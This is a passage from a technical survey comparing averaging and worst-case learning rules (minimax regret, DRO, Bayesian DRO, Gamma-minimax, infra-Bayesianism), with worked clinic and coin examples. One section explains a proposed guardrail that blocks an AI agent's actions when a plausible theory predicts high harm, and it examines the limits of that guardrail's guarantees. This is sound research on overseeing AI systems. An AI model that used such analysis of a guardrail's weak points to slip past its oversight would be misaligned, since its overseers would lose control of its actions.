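$$\text{Regret}_w(\hat\theta)\ \le\ \min_\theta\max_{w'\in W}\text{Regret}_{w'}(\theta)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2d}{n}}+\frac{Bd}{n}\right).$$

$B$ is the largest weight and $\sigma^2$ is the largest mean squared weight. $d$ measures the complexity of the model class and grows with the logarithm of the size of $W$. The min-max term on the right is the extra loss from using one model for every distribution, and it is zero if a single model is best for all of them. The rest is estimation error, which shrinks as $n$ grows. If the family includes a distribution containing only blond men, $\sigma^2$ is about 117. The leading error term is then the same as for 162,770/117, or about 1,387, unweighted photographs, which is the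 number of blond men in the data.

The same analysis gives minimax risk a weaker guarantee than minimax regret when noise levels differ. Suppose an outcome has the same mean under two distributions but a variance of 0.01 under one and 0.20 under the other. Apart from estimation error, the bound for minimax regret guarantees a risk of at most 0.01 under the less noisy distribution, while the bound for minimax risk guarantees only at most 0.20. This gap is in the guarantees and not necessarily in the actual risks, since with unlimited data both rules would predict the common mean and have the same risk.

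Minimax regret can be learned faster than minimax risk. For squared loss and a convex class of models (one in which averaging the predictions of two models gives another model in the class), the estimation error for regret falls in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, so a hundred times as much data cuts it by a factor of 100 instead of 10. Agarwal and Zhang construct a case with two distributions in which minimax risk cannot approach its own optimum faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Regret is easier to estimate because it compares two models on the same cases, so much of the noise cancels.

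### Estimating the best attainable risk

Minimax regret, unlike minimax risk, requires the user to estimate the lowest attainable risk under every alternative. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm also solves a full training problem in each round, and they suggest about $n^2$ rounds. Zhang and colleagues instead make small updates from individual cases. They train one extra model per group alongside the main one, and the error shrinks at a nearly optimal rate. With many groups, they suggest comparing the main model to a single reference model, which takes less computation but no longer measures regret exactly.

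The idea also works outside neural networks. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, build it into random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They prove that a bound on the worst regret over the groups also holds for every mixture of them. If $R_q$ is the risk under a mixture with weights $q_k$, then

$$R_q(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}R_q(\theta')\ \le\ \sum_kq_k\Big[R_{P_k}(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}R_{P_k}(\theta')\Big],$$

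because a single model cannot have a lower average risk than a separate best model for each group. If the inputs have the same distribution everywhere, and the model class is rich enough, the bound extends to new places where the average outcome for each input is a fixed weighted average of those in the training groups. For plain squared error, this extension can fail when noise levels differ.

Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, treat the observed groups as a sample from a larger population of groups. Their guarantee also covers unseen groups if the observed ones approximate them well. The method suits data with many groups, such as the records they analyze from hundreds of kidney transplant centers.

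Researchers have also combined regret with ambiguity sets, often using a stricter benchmark. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (Bitar, 2024) compares each decision with the best one in hindsight. For linear costs and a Wasserstein ball, the worst-case expected regret equals the expected regret under the reference distribution plus a penalty that pulls the decision toward the center of the allowed range. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses the same kind of benchmark for control systems and notes that these controllers can be less conservative but may have a higher worst-case cost.

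Small groups make the lowest attainable risk hard to estimate. If the estimate is too high, it hides regret, and the group gets too little weight. If it is too low, the group seems to have room for improvement that doesn't exist. Konti and colleagues estimate it by cross-validation, training on part of a group's data and testing on the rest, and then subtract a margin of error so as not to hide regret. On a US health survey, with the features divided so that the groups had different attainable losses, their method had a worst-group regret of 0.278, against 0.299 to 0.373 for three competing methods. (It also includes a component that helps groups learn from each other, so the regret objective may not deserve all the credit.)

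The method did worse on four cardiology hospitals' datasets, which again shared no features. Its worst-group regret was 0.219, while the alternatives ranged from 0.178 to 0.201. Konti and colleagues suspect that the causes were unreliable estimates and the information-sharing component. The Swiss hospital had only 123 patients, and the margin of error lowered the estimate of its best attainable loss from 0.237 to 0.027. A model with a loss of 0.237 there would still appear to have a regret of 0.21.

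## Methods that combine a prior with a worst case

A user can combine averaging with protection against the worst case. The argument for combining them is that a posterior is a good way to express which distributions are more plausible, and a pure worst-case rule leaves out most of this information. But a posterior inherits any mistake in the prior or the model, so a pure Bayesian trusts it too much. Taking the worst case over distributions near the posterior can hedge against such mistakes.

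### A weighted sum of the two objectives

In *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*, Wang and colleagues start from the Dirichlet process objective, with weight $\beta$ on the risk under the user's guess $G$ and $1-\beta$ on the training loss. To avoid relying on a single guess, they replace the risk under $G$ with the worst risk in a ball around $G$. That still requires a guess, so in the version they test, they center the ball on the data:

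$$\min_\theta\ \beta\max_{P:\,d(P,\hat P_n)\le\varepsilon}R_P(\theta)+(1-\beta)\,R_{\hat P_n}(\theta).$$

This is ERM when $\beta=0$ and DRO when $\beta=1$. The guess has disappeared, so the only Bayesian element left is the weight.

Their main argument for the mixture concerns the optimal value of the training problem, viewed as an estimate of the lowest attainable risk under the distribution $P$ that produced the data. They prove that for every $n$ some weight $\beta$ makes this estimate unbiased, i.e., correct on average over random samples. The proof has three steps:

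1. The lowest training loss is too low on average, because ERM adapts the model to the sample.
2. DRO's optimal value is too high on average, if the ball contains $P$.
3. The mixture's optimal value rises continuously from the first to the second as $\beta$ goes from 0 to 1, so at some weight its average equals the true value.

Suppose the lowest attainable risk is 0.20, and the average optimal values are 0.16 for ERM and 0.28 for DRO. The mixture's average optimal value is a concave function of $\beta$, so the $\beta$ that makes it an unbiased estimate of the lowest attainable risk is at most one third. But this calculation requires knowing the lowest attainable risk, which is the quantity being estimated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show how to find $\beta$ and suggest tuning it, for example with the bootstrap, which resamples the training data. Even if the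 estimate is unbiased, the chosen model may not have a low risk.

In some simple cases, the mixture is equivalent to DRO with a smaller ball. The four patients used earlier to illustrate the chi-square ball had a mean loss of 0.400 and a worst case of 0.512 at a radius of 0.1. With $\beta=0.3$, the mixture gives $0.7\times0.400+0.3\times0.512\approx0.434$. DRO gives the same value at a radius of $0.3^2\times0.1=0.009$, because the worst case adds $\sqrt{\varepsilon V}$ to the mean. For the linear models in which a Wasserstein ball amounts to a penalty of $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$, the mixture's penalty is $\beta\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$, which is the same as that of DRO with radius $\beta\varepsilon$. For larger balls or other losses, the weight can have an effect that changing the radius cannot reproduce.

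Wang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained support vector machines, linear classifiers that use the hinge loss, to separate 1 from 7, 3 from 8 and 4 from 9. Each pair had about 14,000 to 15,000 images. In each of 100 random splits, they trained on four fifths of the images and tested on the rest. They tried radii from 0.0001 to 0.09 and weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Accuracy peaked at radii between 0.005 and 0.05. At a radius of 0.05, ERM had the lowest average accuracy and varied the most between splits. The mixture did best, and a weight of 0.3 was slightly better than the others.

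The experiment provides little evidence about distribution shift, because the training and test images came from the same pool. It also doesn't show whether the mixture beats an ordinary posterior average, because it has no separate Bayesian baseline. Wang and colleagues compared the methods at settings that had given high test accuracy, and the radius of 0.05 was at the upper end of the range that worked well. If the penalty formula applied exactly, a weight of 0.3 would reduce the effective radius to 0.015, near the middle of that range. The formula is not quite exact here, because their adversary could also change labels at a finite cost. The mixture's advantage over DRO may therefore come from a better effective radius. This explanation fits their claim that the radius matters less in the mixture.

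### Are Bayesian solutions robust?

To compare the methods, Wang and Wang propose a definition of distributional robustness. Let $P$ be the true distribution. A model $\theta$ is $(\varepsilon,L)$-robust if

$$\Big|R_{P'}(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}R_P(\theta')\Big|\le L\qquad\text{for every }P'\text{ with }d(P',P)\le\varepsilon.$$

A smaller $L$ means a more robust model. Because of the absolute value, a model can count as less robust if its risk would fall sharply under some shift. Wang and Wang also give a one-sided version that limits only increases in risk, and they prove that minimizing its $L$ is the same as DRO with a ball around $P$. In practice the ball has to be around an estimate of $P$, and the estimation error adds a term to $L$.

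For Bayesian methods they use Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative quantity with mean $m$ exceeds $L$ with probability at most $m/L$. Let $\pi$ be the user's probability distribution over distributions. For any non-negative loss,

$$\Pr_{P'\sim\pi}\big[R_{P'}(\theta)\le L\big]\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\mathbb E_{P'\sim\pi}R_{P'}(\theta)}{L}.$$

A Bayesian minimizes the numerator and so obtains the best guarantee of this form. If the average risk is 0.05, the risk is at most 0.5 with probability at least 90%. The version that matches the definition of robustness adds the lowest attainable risk to the numerator. If that risk is 0.04, the guaranteed probability falls to 82%.

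The weakness is that the probability is computed under $\pi$, which represents the user's beliefs. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that the next hospital resembles the old ones, where the model's risk is 0.04, and assigns 1% probability to a very different hospital, where the risk is 0.60. The average risk under $\pi$ is 0.0456, so the risk is at most 0.456 with probability at least 90%. If half of all new hospitals are in fact very different, the model will exceed that limit at half of them. The inequality is still correct, but only as a statement about what the developer believed. When a DRO guarantee is that the ball contains the true distribution with probability 95%, that probability comes from the random sampling of real data, although the guarantee also needs assumptions about the true distribution.

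Wang and Wang also prove that regularized training, which minimizes $R_{\hat P_n}(\theta)+\lambda f(\theta)$, is a Bayesian method if some distribution $G$ satisfies $f(\theta)=R_G(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. The penalty is then the risk on imaginary data. Ridge regression is a good example. It combines squared loss with a penalty of $\|\theta\|^2$, the squared length of the coefficient vector. Let $G$ consist of imaginary patients whose outcomes are all 0 and whose features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

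$$R_G(\theta)=\mathbb E(0-\theta^\top x)^2=\|\theta\|^2.$$

With 100 real patients and $\lambda=0.05$, ridge regression is the same as adding five imaginary patients' worth of data to the sample.

The condition is more restrictive than Wang and Wang suggest. The logistic loss grows at most in proportion to the length of $\theta$, so no choice of $G$ can produce a squared penalty for it. They describe how to construct a suitable $G$, but the distribution they construct changes with $\theta$, so it isn't a single prior.

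### A ball around every model in the posterior

Bayesian distributionally robust optimization, or Bayesian DRO, uses the posterior more directly. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2021), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, begin with a family of distributions $P_w$, such as all Gaussians, and a posterior over $w$. They put a Kullback-Leibler ball around each member of the family, find the worst case in each ball, and average the worst cases:

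$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\Big[\max_{P:\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_w)\le\varepsilon}R_P(\theta)\Big].$$

The posterior accounts for uncertainty about $w$, and the balls account for the possibility that no member of the family is correct. With a radius of zero, the method is ordinary Bayesian averaging. If every $w$ has the same ambiguity set, averaging has no effect and the method is DRO.

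For a small radius, the worst case in each ball is approximately $\mu_w+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,\sigma_w$, where $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are the mean and standard deviation of the loss under $P_w$. Bayesian DRO therefore penalizes variation in the loss within each model, but it does not directly penalize disagreement between models. Suppose one model gives a loss of 0 with certainty, another gives a loss of 1 with certainty, and each has a posterior probability of one half. A Kullback-Leibler ball around a distribution with only one possible outcome contains only that distribution, so Bayesian DRO gives 0.5 at any radius.

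Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, object that Bayesian DRO does not minimize a worst case at all, only an average of worst cases, and so has no single least favorable distribution that a user could inspect. They propose two alternatives, each with one ambiguity set built from the posterior:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ball around the posterior predictive:}\quad &\mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\|\,\mathbb E_{w\mid D}P_w\big)\le\varepsilon\\
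\text{bound on the expected divergence:}\quad &\mathbb E_{w\mid D}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_w)\le\varepsilon
\end{aligned}
$$

Using a ball around the posterior predictive means averaging the models first and then finding the worst distribution near the average. With the two models above, the average is a fair coin toss between losses of 0 and 1, and a radius of 0.02 raises the worst-case expected loss to about 0.6, so disagreement between models now matters. Bounding the expected divergence instead gives a set that contains only distributions close to the plausible models on average. No distribution is close to both of these models, so the set is empty.

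A less extreme example allows an exact comparison. Suppose the cost of treating a patient is Gaussian with a known standard deviation of 10 and an unknown mean $\mu$ with a flat prior. After $n$ patients, the posterior for $\mu$ has variance $100/n$, so the posterior predictive has variance $100+100/n$. For the expected divergence, Dellaporta and colleagues derive the identity

$$\mathbb E_{w\mid D}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_w)=\mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\|\,\mathcal N(m,100)\big)+\frac{100/n}{2\times100},$$

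where $m$ is the posterior mean. The set is therefore a ball around $\mathcal N(m,100)$ with its radius reduced by $1/(2n)$. In a ball of radius $r$ around a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, the highest possible mean is $s\sqrt{2r}$ above the center. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, each method adds the following amount to the expected cost:

| Patients observed | Bayesian DRO | Ball around the posterior predictive | Bound on the expected divergence |
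|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.47 | 4.90 | 0 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 4.58 | 3.87 |
| Unlimited | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

At a fixed radius, scarce data make the ball around the posterior predictive more cautious and the bound on the expected divergence less cautious, while Bayesian DRO doesn't react. With fewer than five patients, the expected-divergence set is empty. The radius for that set must therefore grow when data are scarce. Dellaporta and colleagues calculate how large it must be to include the true distribution. In this example, with $\mu^*$ for the true mean, the answer is

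$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{(\mu^*-m)^2+100/n}{200}.$$

At that radius, the method adds exactly $|\mu^*-m|$, the size of the error in the estimated mean. Since $\mu^*$ is unknown, the method approximates the radius from the data.

The ball around the posterior predictive needs a smaller radius to include the true distribution, but its worst-case expected cost can be infinite. This happens when the standard deviation is also unknown, because the usual posterior predictive is then a Student t distribution, which has heavy tails. In that case, users have to replace the posterior predictive with a finite sample of simulated outcomes. Bounding the expected divergence instead avoids this problem for many standard models.

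Both papers by this group test the methods on the newsvendor problem, a version of Scarf's inventory problem with perishable products. In the 2025 paper, each unsold unit costs 3 and each unit of unmet demand costs 8. The methods had 20 observations of demand, and Dellaporta and colleagues repeated the experiment 500 times for each type of demand. They compared the mean and variance of the cost on new data over a range of radii:

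- When demand for five products followed a Gaussian distribution and the model was correct, both new methods beat Bayesian DRO, achieving a lower mean and a lower variance at once.
- When demand was exponential and the model was correct, they beat Bayesian DRO only at its larger radii and with few simulated outcomes.
- When demand followed a truncated Gaussian and the model wrongly assumed an ordinary one, the bound on the expected divergence did best with 25 or 100 simulated outcomes. With 900, all three methods performed similarly.

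Much of the advantage seems to be computational. Bayesian DRO has to simulate parameters from the posterior and then outcomes for each parameter, so 25 simulations might mean five outcomes for each of five parameters. *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2024) found the same pattern for a single product with Gaussian demand. Bounding the expected divergence did better than Bayesian DRO with 25 and 100 simulations and about as well with 900. In all of these tests, the new demand came from the same distribution as the old, so the tests cover sampling error and a wrong model but not distribution shift.

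A test on real stock returns comes closer to a distribution shift. In the 2025 paper, Dellaporta and colleagues fitted a Gaussian model to 52 weeks of returns on 28 stocks, chose a portfolio, and followed it for the next 12 weeks, repeating this for 109 periods. Bayesian DRO and the bound on the expected divergence performed similarly, and the ball around the posterior predictive did worse. The bound took about 0.01 seconds to solve, and Bayesian DRO took more than 3.

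These comparisons are mainly between methods that combine a posterior with a worst case. Shapiro and colleagues also compared Bayesian DRO with ordinary DRO and concluded that which to choose for general problems remains an open question. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) examines how sensitive Bayesian DRO is to its posterior and its likelihood.

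### A worst case over priors

Another approach keeps the Bayesian calculation but drops the requirement to name one prior. Under Gamma-minimax, the user supplies a set $\Gamma$ of priors and chooses the decision whose expected loss is lowest under the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\pi\in\Gamma}\ \mathbb E_{P\sim\pi}R_P(\theta).$$

*Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) places the Gamma-minimax rule between the ordinary Bayesian rule, which it matches when the set of priors $\Gamma$ contains only one prior, and Wald's minimax rule, which it matches when $\Gamma$ contains every prior.

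Suppose that in the clinic where the pneumonia rate is either 10% or 30%, an untreated case now has a loss of 4 instead of 9, while an unnecessary treatment still has a loss of 1. If $q$ is the probability of the higher rate, the expected loss is $0.9-0.2q$ with treatment and $0.4+0.8q$ without it. A Bayesian with $q=0.4$ withholds treatment, because 0.72 is less than 0.82. If the doctors can only agree that $q$ is between 0.3 and 0.6, the worst expected losses are 0.84 with treatment and 0.88 without it, so the Gamma-minimax decision is to treat. If they can narrow the range to between 0.3 and 0.5, the worst expected loss without treatment falls to 0.80, and the decision changes to withholding treatment.

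*Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) defines $\Gamma$ by a finite list of constraints, for instance on the prior probability that some quantity lies in a given interval. Experts may find it easier to agree on such constraints than on a whole prior. At least before any data arrive, Gamma-minimax is DRO over the set of mean distributions, because only a prior's mean distribution affects the average risk.

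Learning from data is harder with a set of priors than with one. A Bayesian with one prior chooses the same action whether they make a complete plan in advance or decide after seeing the data. With a set of priors, the two approaches can lead to different actions, as *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) discusses.

An example with two coins shows the conflict. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads with an unknown probability $z$ between 10% and 90%. Someone tosses both out of sight, and you may bet that the first coin shows heads. You lose 1 if you bet and are wrong, nothing if you bet and are right, and 0.6 if you decline. Before deciding, you learn whether the two coins match.

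If you plan in advance, the best plan is to bet no matter what you learn, because the first coin is fair and the expected loss is 0.5 for every $z$. If you then learn that the coins match, the first coin shows heads exactly when the second does, which has probability $z$. The worst expected loss from betting is now 0.9, so under a worst-case rule applied to the updated priors, you should decline. If you learn that the coins don't match, the probability that the first coin shows heads is $1-z$, and you should again decline. You would therefore abandon your plan whatever you learned, even though it had the lower worst-case loss when you made it.

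### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020, as part of a research program on AI alignment. It assumes that the real world is too complicated for any learner's hypotheses to include a fully correct description of it. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution, which must assign a probability to everything, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, one hypothesis could be that the first coin is fair and the second lands heads between 10% and 90% of the time.

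Each set $h$ has a prior probability $p(h)$. The learner evaluates a decision by its worst case in each set and then averages over the sets:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_h p(h)\max_{P\in h}R_P(\theta).$$

This has the same form as Bayesian DRO, but the sets can have almost any shape and do not need to be balls around a simple model.

The update rule is designed to prevent the conflict in the coin example. Updating each distribution separately discards what would have happened under other observations. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps that information. After an observation $E$, each distribution $P$ in a set retains two things: the original probabilities of the outcomes consistent with $E$, without rescaling them to sum to 1, and a constant equal to the expected loss that the plan would have incurred if $E$ had not happened. For a single set $h$, the worst case of an action $a$ is then

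$$\max_{P\in h}\ \Big\{P(E)\,\mathbb E_P[\ell(a)\mid E]+P(\text{not }E)\,\mathbb E_P[\ell(\text{plan})\mid\text{not }E]\Big\}.$$

A final rescaling puts the values back on a standard scale and doesn't change which action is best.

In the coin example, suppose the coins match and the plan was to bet in either case. Betting has an expected loss of $0.5(1-z)+0.5z=0.5$ for every $z$. Declining has an expected loss of $0.5\times0.6+0.5z$, which can be as high as 0.75, so the rule keeps to the plan and bets. A high value of $z$ makes the bet safer when the coins match and riskier when they don't, and the two effects cancel only if the calculation includes both cases. The drawback is that the learner's choice depends on losses in situations that it knows did not occur, and it must remember what it planned to do in them.

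*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the theory to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, and reports better worst-case performance than classical methods. The comparison favors infra-Bayesian agents because they optimize worst-case performance.

### Bounding harm with cautious but plausible theories

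In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) want a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if the probability of harm is too high. This probability depends on the true theory of how the world works, which nobody knows. A worst case over all possible theories would forbid almost every action, since almost any action leads to disaster under some theory, so they use a posterior to exclude the far-fetched theories.

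They illustrate the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One unknown member is right. Averaging the members' harm predictions can hide a correct warning from a minority. Taking the highest prediction always gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm. In reality some theories are much more plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues choose the theory that maximizes the product of plausibility and predicted harm:

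$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_\tau\ P(\tau\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D),$$

where $x$ is the proposed action and its context. The guardrail uses the harm probability that $\tilde\tau$ predicts. For example, with three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

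The Bayesian average is the sum of the products, about 5%. The worst case is 90%. The rule selects theory B and gives 30%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, if the observations are independent draws from the true theory, the harm probability from $\tilde\tau$ is eventually at least as high as the true one. This is because the posterior probability of the true theory tends to 1, so any theory with a larger product must assign at least as high a probability to harm. The proof requires a countable set of distinct theories, with a nonzero prior probability on the true one, and it doesn't establish how much data is enough. In the example, the bound of 30% is still far too low if theory C is true.

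A stricter rule gives a guarantee at every sample size, even if the observations depend on each other. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $p$ its prior probability, and $P(D)$ the average probability of the data under the prior. The posterior probability of $\tau^*$ is $p$ divided by the ratio $P(D)/P(D\mid\tau^*)$. Under $\tau^*$, this ratio has a mean of at most 1 at every step, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of $\tau^*$ never falls below $\delta p$.

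If $p$ is at least 10% and $\delta$ is 5%, the guardrail should consider every theory with a posterior of at least 0.5% and use the highest harm prediction among them. In the example, this includes theory C and gives a harm prediction of 90%. A smaller $\delta$ makes the guarantee more certain but includes more theories, so the guardrail tends to block more harmless actions. The user also needs a lower limit on $p$, which is a strong requirement for a theory nobody has identified.

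Another practical obstacle is that computing a posterior over rich theories of the world is very hard. Bengio and colleagues also leave the process for generating data about harm to future work. They present their results as a step toward a guardrail and list the remaining problems as open.

### Choosing data for robust decisions

The same combination can guide which data to collect. Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for a new patient and can first look up the outcomes of a few earlier patients. Some of the new patient's measurements, such as a cholesterol reading, may vary. The value of a treatment $d$ is its worst outcome over all readings within $\varepsilon$ of the recorded one:

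$$V_d=\min_{|x'-x|\le\varepsilon}U_d(x'),$$

where $U_d(x')$ is the outcome of the treatment at the reading $x'$, with higher values being better. If treatment A scores 10 at the recorded reading but could fall to 4 nearby, while B scores 8 and never falls below 7, the robust choice is B.

The doctor doesn't know the curves $U_d$ exactly, so the method uses a posterior over them. Each draw from the posterior gives one curve per treatment, and the robust choice for that draw is the treatment whose curve has the best worst case. If B is the robust choice in 70% of the draws, it has a 70% probability of being the robust choice. The method then looks up the earlier patient whose outcome should most reduce the uncertainty about which treatment is the robust choice. The posterior covers what the doctor could learn from more data, while the worst case covers variation in the reading itself.

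Harikumar and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with three possible decisions, one of which had a smoother outcome curve than the others. They compared it with five other ways of choosing data, including a method that also targets the best decision but ignores perturbations. With perturbations of up to 0.3 or 0.5, the robust method had the best average outcome, worst case and results in the lowest tenth. It also changed its preferred decision less often as data arrived. Without perturbations, the method that ignores them was more accurate.

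On records of patients with osteoarthritis, where the decision was when to schedule a follow-up, the robust method matched or beat the alternatives at $\varepsilon=0.7$. At $\varepsilon=20$ it performed worse because the worst case was too pessimistic. On the artificial data, small values of $\varepsilon$ worked best against small perturbations, and intermediate values worked better against larger ones. Harikumar and colleagues assume that the doctor can name the measurements that might vary and choose $\varepsilon$ sensibly.

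## What averaging and worst-case rules give up

Anyone using a hybrid method still has to choose how much weight to give the worst case, so the method doesn't settle whether a learner should optimize for the average or the worst case. The choice between them is easiest to examine in a problem with one unknown number.

### Ten cases, two positives

A clinic has tested ten patients for an infection and found two positives. It must state a probability $q$ that the next patient will test positive. The loss is $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a positive test and 0 for a negative one. If the true rate is $p$, the risk is

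$$R_p(q)=p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The first term is the regret, and the second is the lowest attainable risk. Multiplying out gives $R_p(q)=q^2+(1-2q)\,p$, which is a straight line in $p$ for any fixed answer. The worst rate in an interval is therefore always at one of its ends. The answers follow quickly:

- ERM minimizes the average loss on the ten cases, where the rate is 0.2, so it gives 0.20.
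- A Bayesian with a uniform prior on $p$ has a posterior mean of $(2+1)/(10+2)=0.25$. The average risk depends on the posterior only through this mean, so the answer is 0.25.
- Suppose the clinic guards against every rate from 0 to 0.4. For $q<0.5$ the line slopes upward, so the worst risk is $q^2+0.4(1-2q)$. This is lowest at 0.40, where it equals 0.24. (Any answer of 0.5 or more has a risk of at least 0.25 at $p=0$.)
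- Guarding against every rate from 0 to 1 gives 0.50, which makes the line flat at 0.25. Any other answer has a higher risk at one of the two ends.
- Minimax regret over rates from 0 to 0.4 minimizes the larger of $q^2$ and $(0.4-q)^2$, which gives the midpoint, 0.20. It matches ERM only because the interval is centered on the sample rate.
- An equal mix of the worst-case risk (0 to 0.4) and the empirical risk is $q^2+0.3(1-2q)$ for $q<0.5$, which is lowest at 0.30.

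| Rule | Answer | Risk at $p=0.2$ | Risk at $p=0.4$ | Risk at $p=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.280 | 0.400 |
| Uniform prior | 0.25 | 0.1625 | 0.2625 | 0.3625 |
| Worst case, 0 to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.280 |
| Worst case, 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Equal mix | 0.30 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.330 |

Compared with the Bayesian answer, the worst-case answer of 0.40 raises the risk by 0.0375 if the rate is 0.2 and lowers it by 0.0225 if the rate is 0.4. The two answers have equal risk at a rate of 0.325, and the Bayesian assigns a probability of 25% to higher rates. At a rate of 0.6, which lies outside the set, the risk of the 0.40 answer exceeds its guarantee of 0.24. That answer still has a lower risk than the smaller ones, because the rate moved in the direction that the clinic had guarded against. The answer of 0.50 keeps its guarantee at every rate,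 but it does not depend on the data and would be the same if all ten tests had been negative.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively" rational if it does at least as well as the alternative under every prior in a set, and "subjectively" rational if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's. If the clinic can really exclude rates above 0.4, then 0.40 is objectively better than 0.50, because its risk never exceeds 0.24. Neither 0.25 nor 0.40 is objectively better than the other, since each does better at some rates. Every answer from 0 to 0.4 is the best one for some rate in the set, and averaging and worst-case rules differ in how they choose among these answers.

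### The worst-case answer as a Bayesian answer

Someone who is certain that the rate is 0.4 should also answer 0.40. And if the answer is 0.40, the worst rate in the set is 0.4. Neither the clinic nor an imaginary adversary who picks the rate could gain by changing their choice alone:

$$R_p(0.4)\ \le\ R_{0.4}(0.4)=0.24\ \le\ R_{0.4}(q)\qquad\text{for all }p\in[0,0.4]\text{ and all }q.$$

Such a pair is called a saddle point, and the rate of 0.4 is its least favorable distribution. The order of play then makes no difference:

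$$\min_q\max_p R_p(q)=\max_p\min_q R_p(q).$$

The left side can never be smaller than the right, because the adversary on the left moves second. A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the two are equal. The least favorable distribution is the one that attains the maximum on the right side, where the lowest attainable risk is highest. At rate $p$, the lowest attainable risk is $p(1-p)$. Between 0 and 0.4, this is highest at 0.4, where it equals 0.24, so 0.4 is the least favorable rate.

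Grünwald and Dawid (2004) extend this to general decision problems in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*. They define the entropy of a distribution as the lowest expected loss that any decision can attain under it. For log loss this is Shannon's entropy, and for guessing a number under squared loss it is the variance. At any saddle point, the adversary's distribution has the highest entropy in the set, and the min-max decision is a best response to it. Statisticians had long used the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most uncertain distribution that fits the known facts, without agreeing on its justification. Under log loss, following this principle is the same as minimizing the worst-case expected loss.

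When there are finitely many outcomes and the loss is bounded, it is enough for the set of distributions to be convex (it contains all mixtures of its members) and closed. The two sides of the equation are then equal, and some member of the set has the highest entropy. A min-max decision also exists if the set of possible losses from the available decisions, including random choices among them, is closed. With infinitely many outcomes, one version of the theorem also requires a single compact region that contains nearly all the probability of every distribution in the set, and a loss that is bounded above and upper semicontinuous in the outcome. The log loss is generally unbounded, so it needs different conditions.

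Convexity can ensure that a min-max answer is the best response to some distribution. Suppose the clinic knows that the rate is either 0.1 or 0.9. The min-max answer is 0.50, with a risk of 0.25, although the lowest attainable risk at either rate is 0.09. The least favorable distribution is an equal mixture of the two rates, not either rate alone. Adding mixtures to the set does not change the worst-case risk, because the risk at a mixture is an average of the risks at its parts. The clinic can also average two answers, and the squared loss of the average is never more than the average of the two losses. Averaging the weights of two neural networks can give a loss higher than the average of their losses, so a min-max network need not be the best response to any distribution. This happened in the earlier two-case example, where no fixed weighting gave the group DRO solution.

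Even when a saddle point exists, finding the least favorable distribution may not be enough to identify the min-max rule. In Grünwald and Dawid's example, the task is to guess whether an outcome is positive or negative, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess. If the proportion of positives can be anything from 0 to 100%, the least favorable proportion is 50%, where every way of guessing has the same expected loss. But only guessing by a fair coin toss limits the error rate to 50% for every proportion, while always guessing "positive" is wrong every time if all outcomes are negative.

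### A belief that depends on the loss

Under the theorem's conditions, some Bayesian would make the same choice as a worst-case rule, which answers the objection that no coherent person could choose that way. But the least favorable distribution, which serves as that Bayesian's prior, depends on the loss, and a Bayesian's beliefs do not.

The least favorable rate depends on the loss as well as on the set of rates. If underestimating an infection matters nine times as much, the loss becomes $9(1-q)^2$ for a positive patient and stays $q^2$ for a negative one. The lowest attainable risk is then $9p(1-p)/(1+8p)$, which peaks at $p=0.25$. The least favorable rate has therefore moved from 0.4 to 0.25, although the set of rates is still 0 to 0.4 and the clinic has learned nothing new about the infection. The Bayesian's mean is still 0.25. Both rules now give the same answer, 0.75, so their disagreement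 in the table came from the loss as well as the beliefs.

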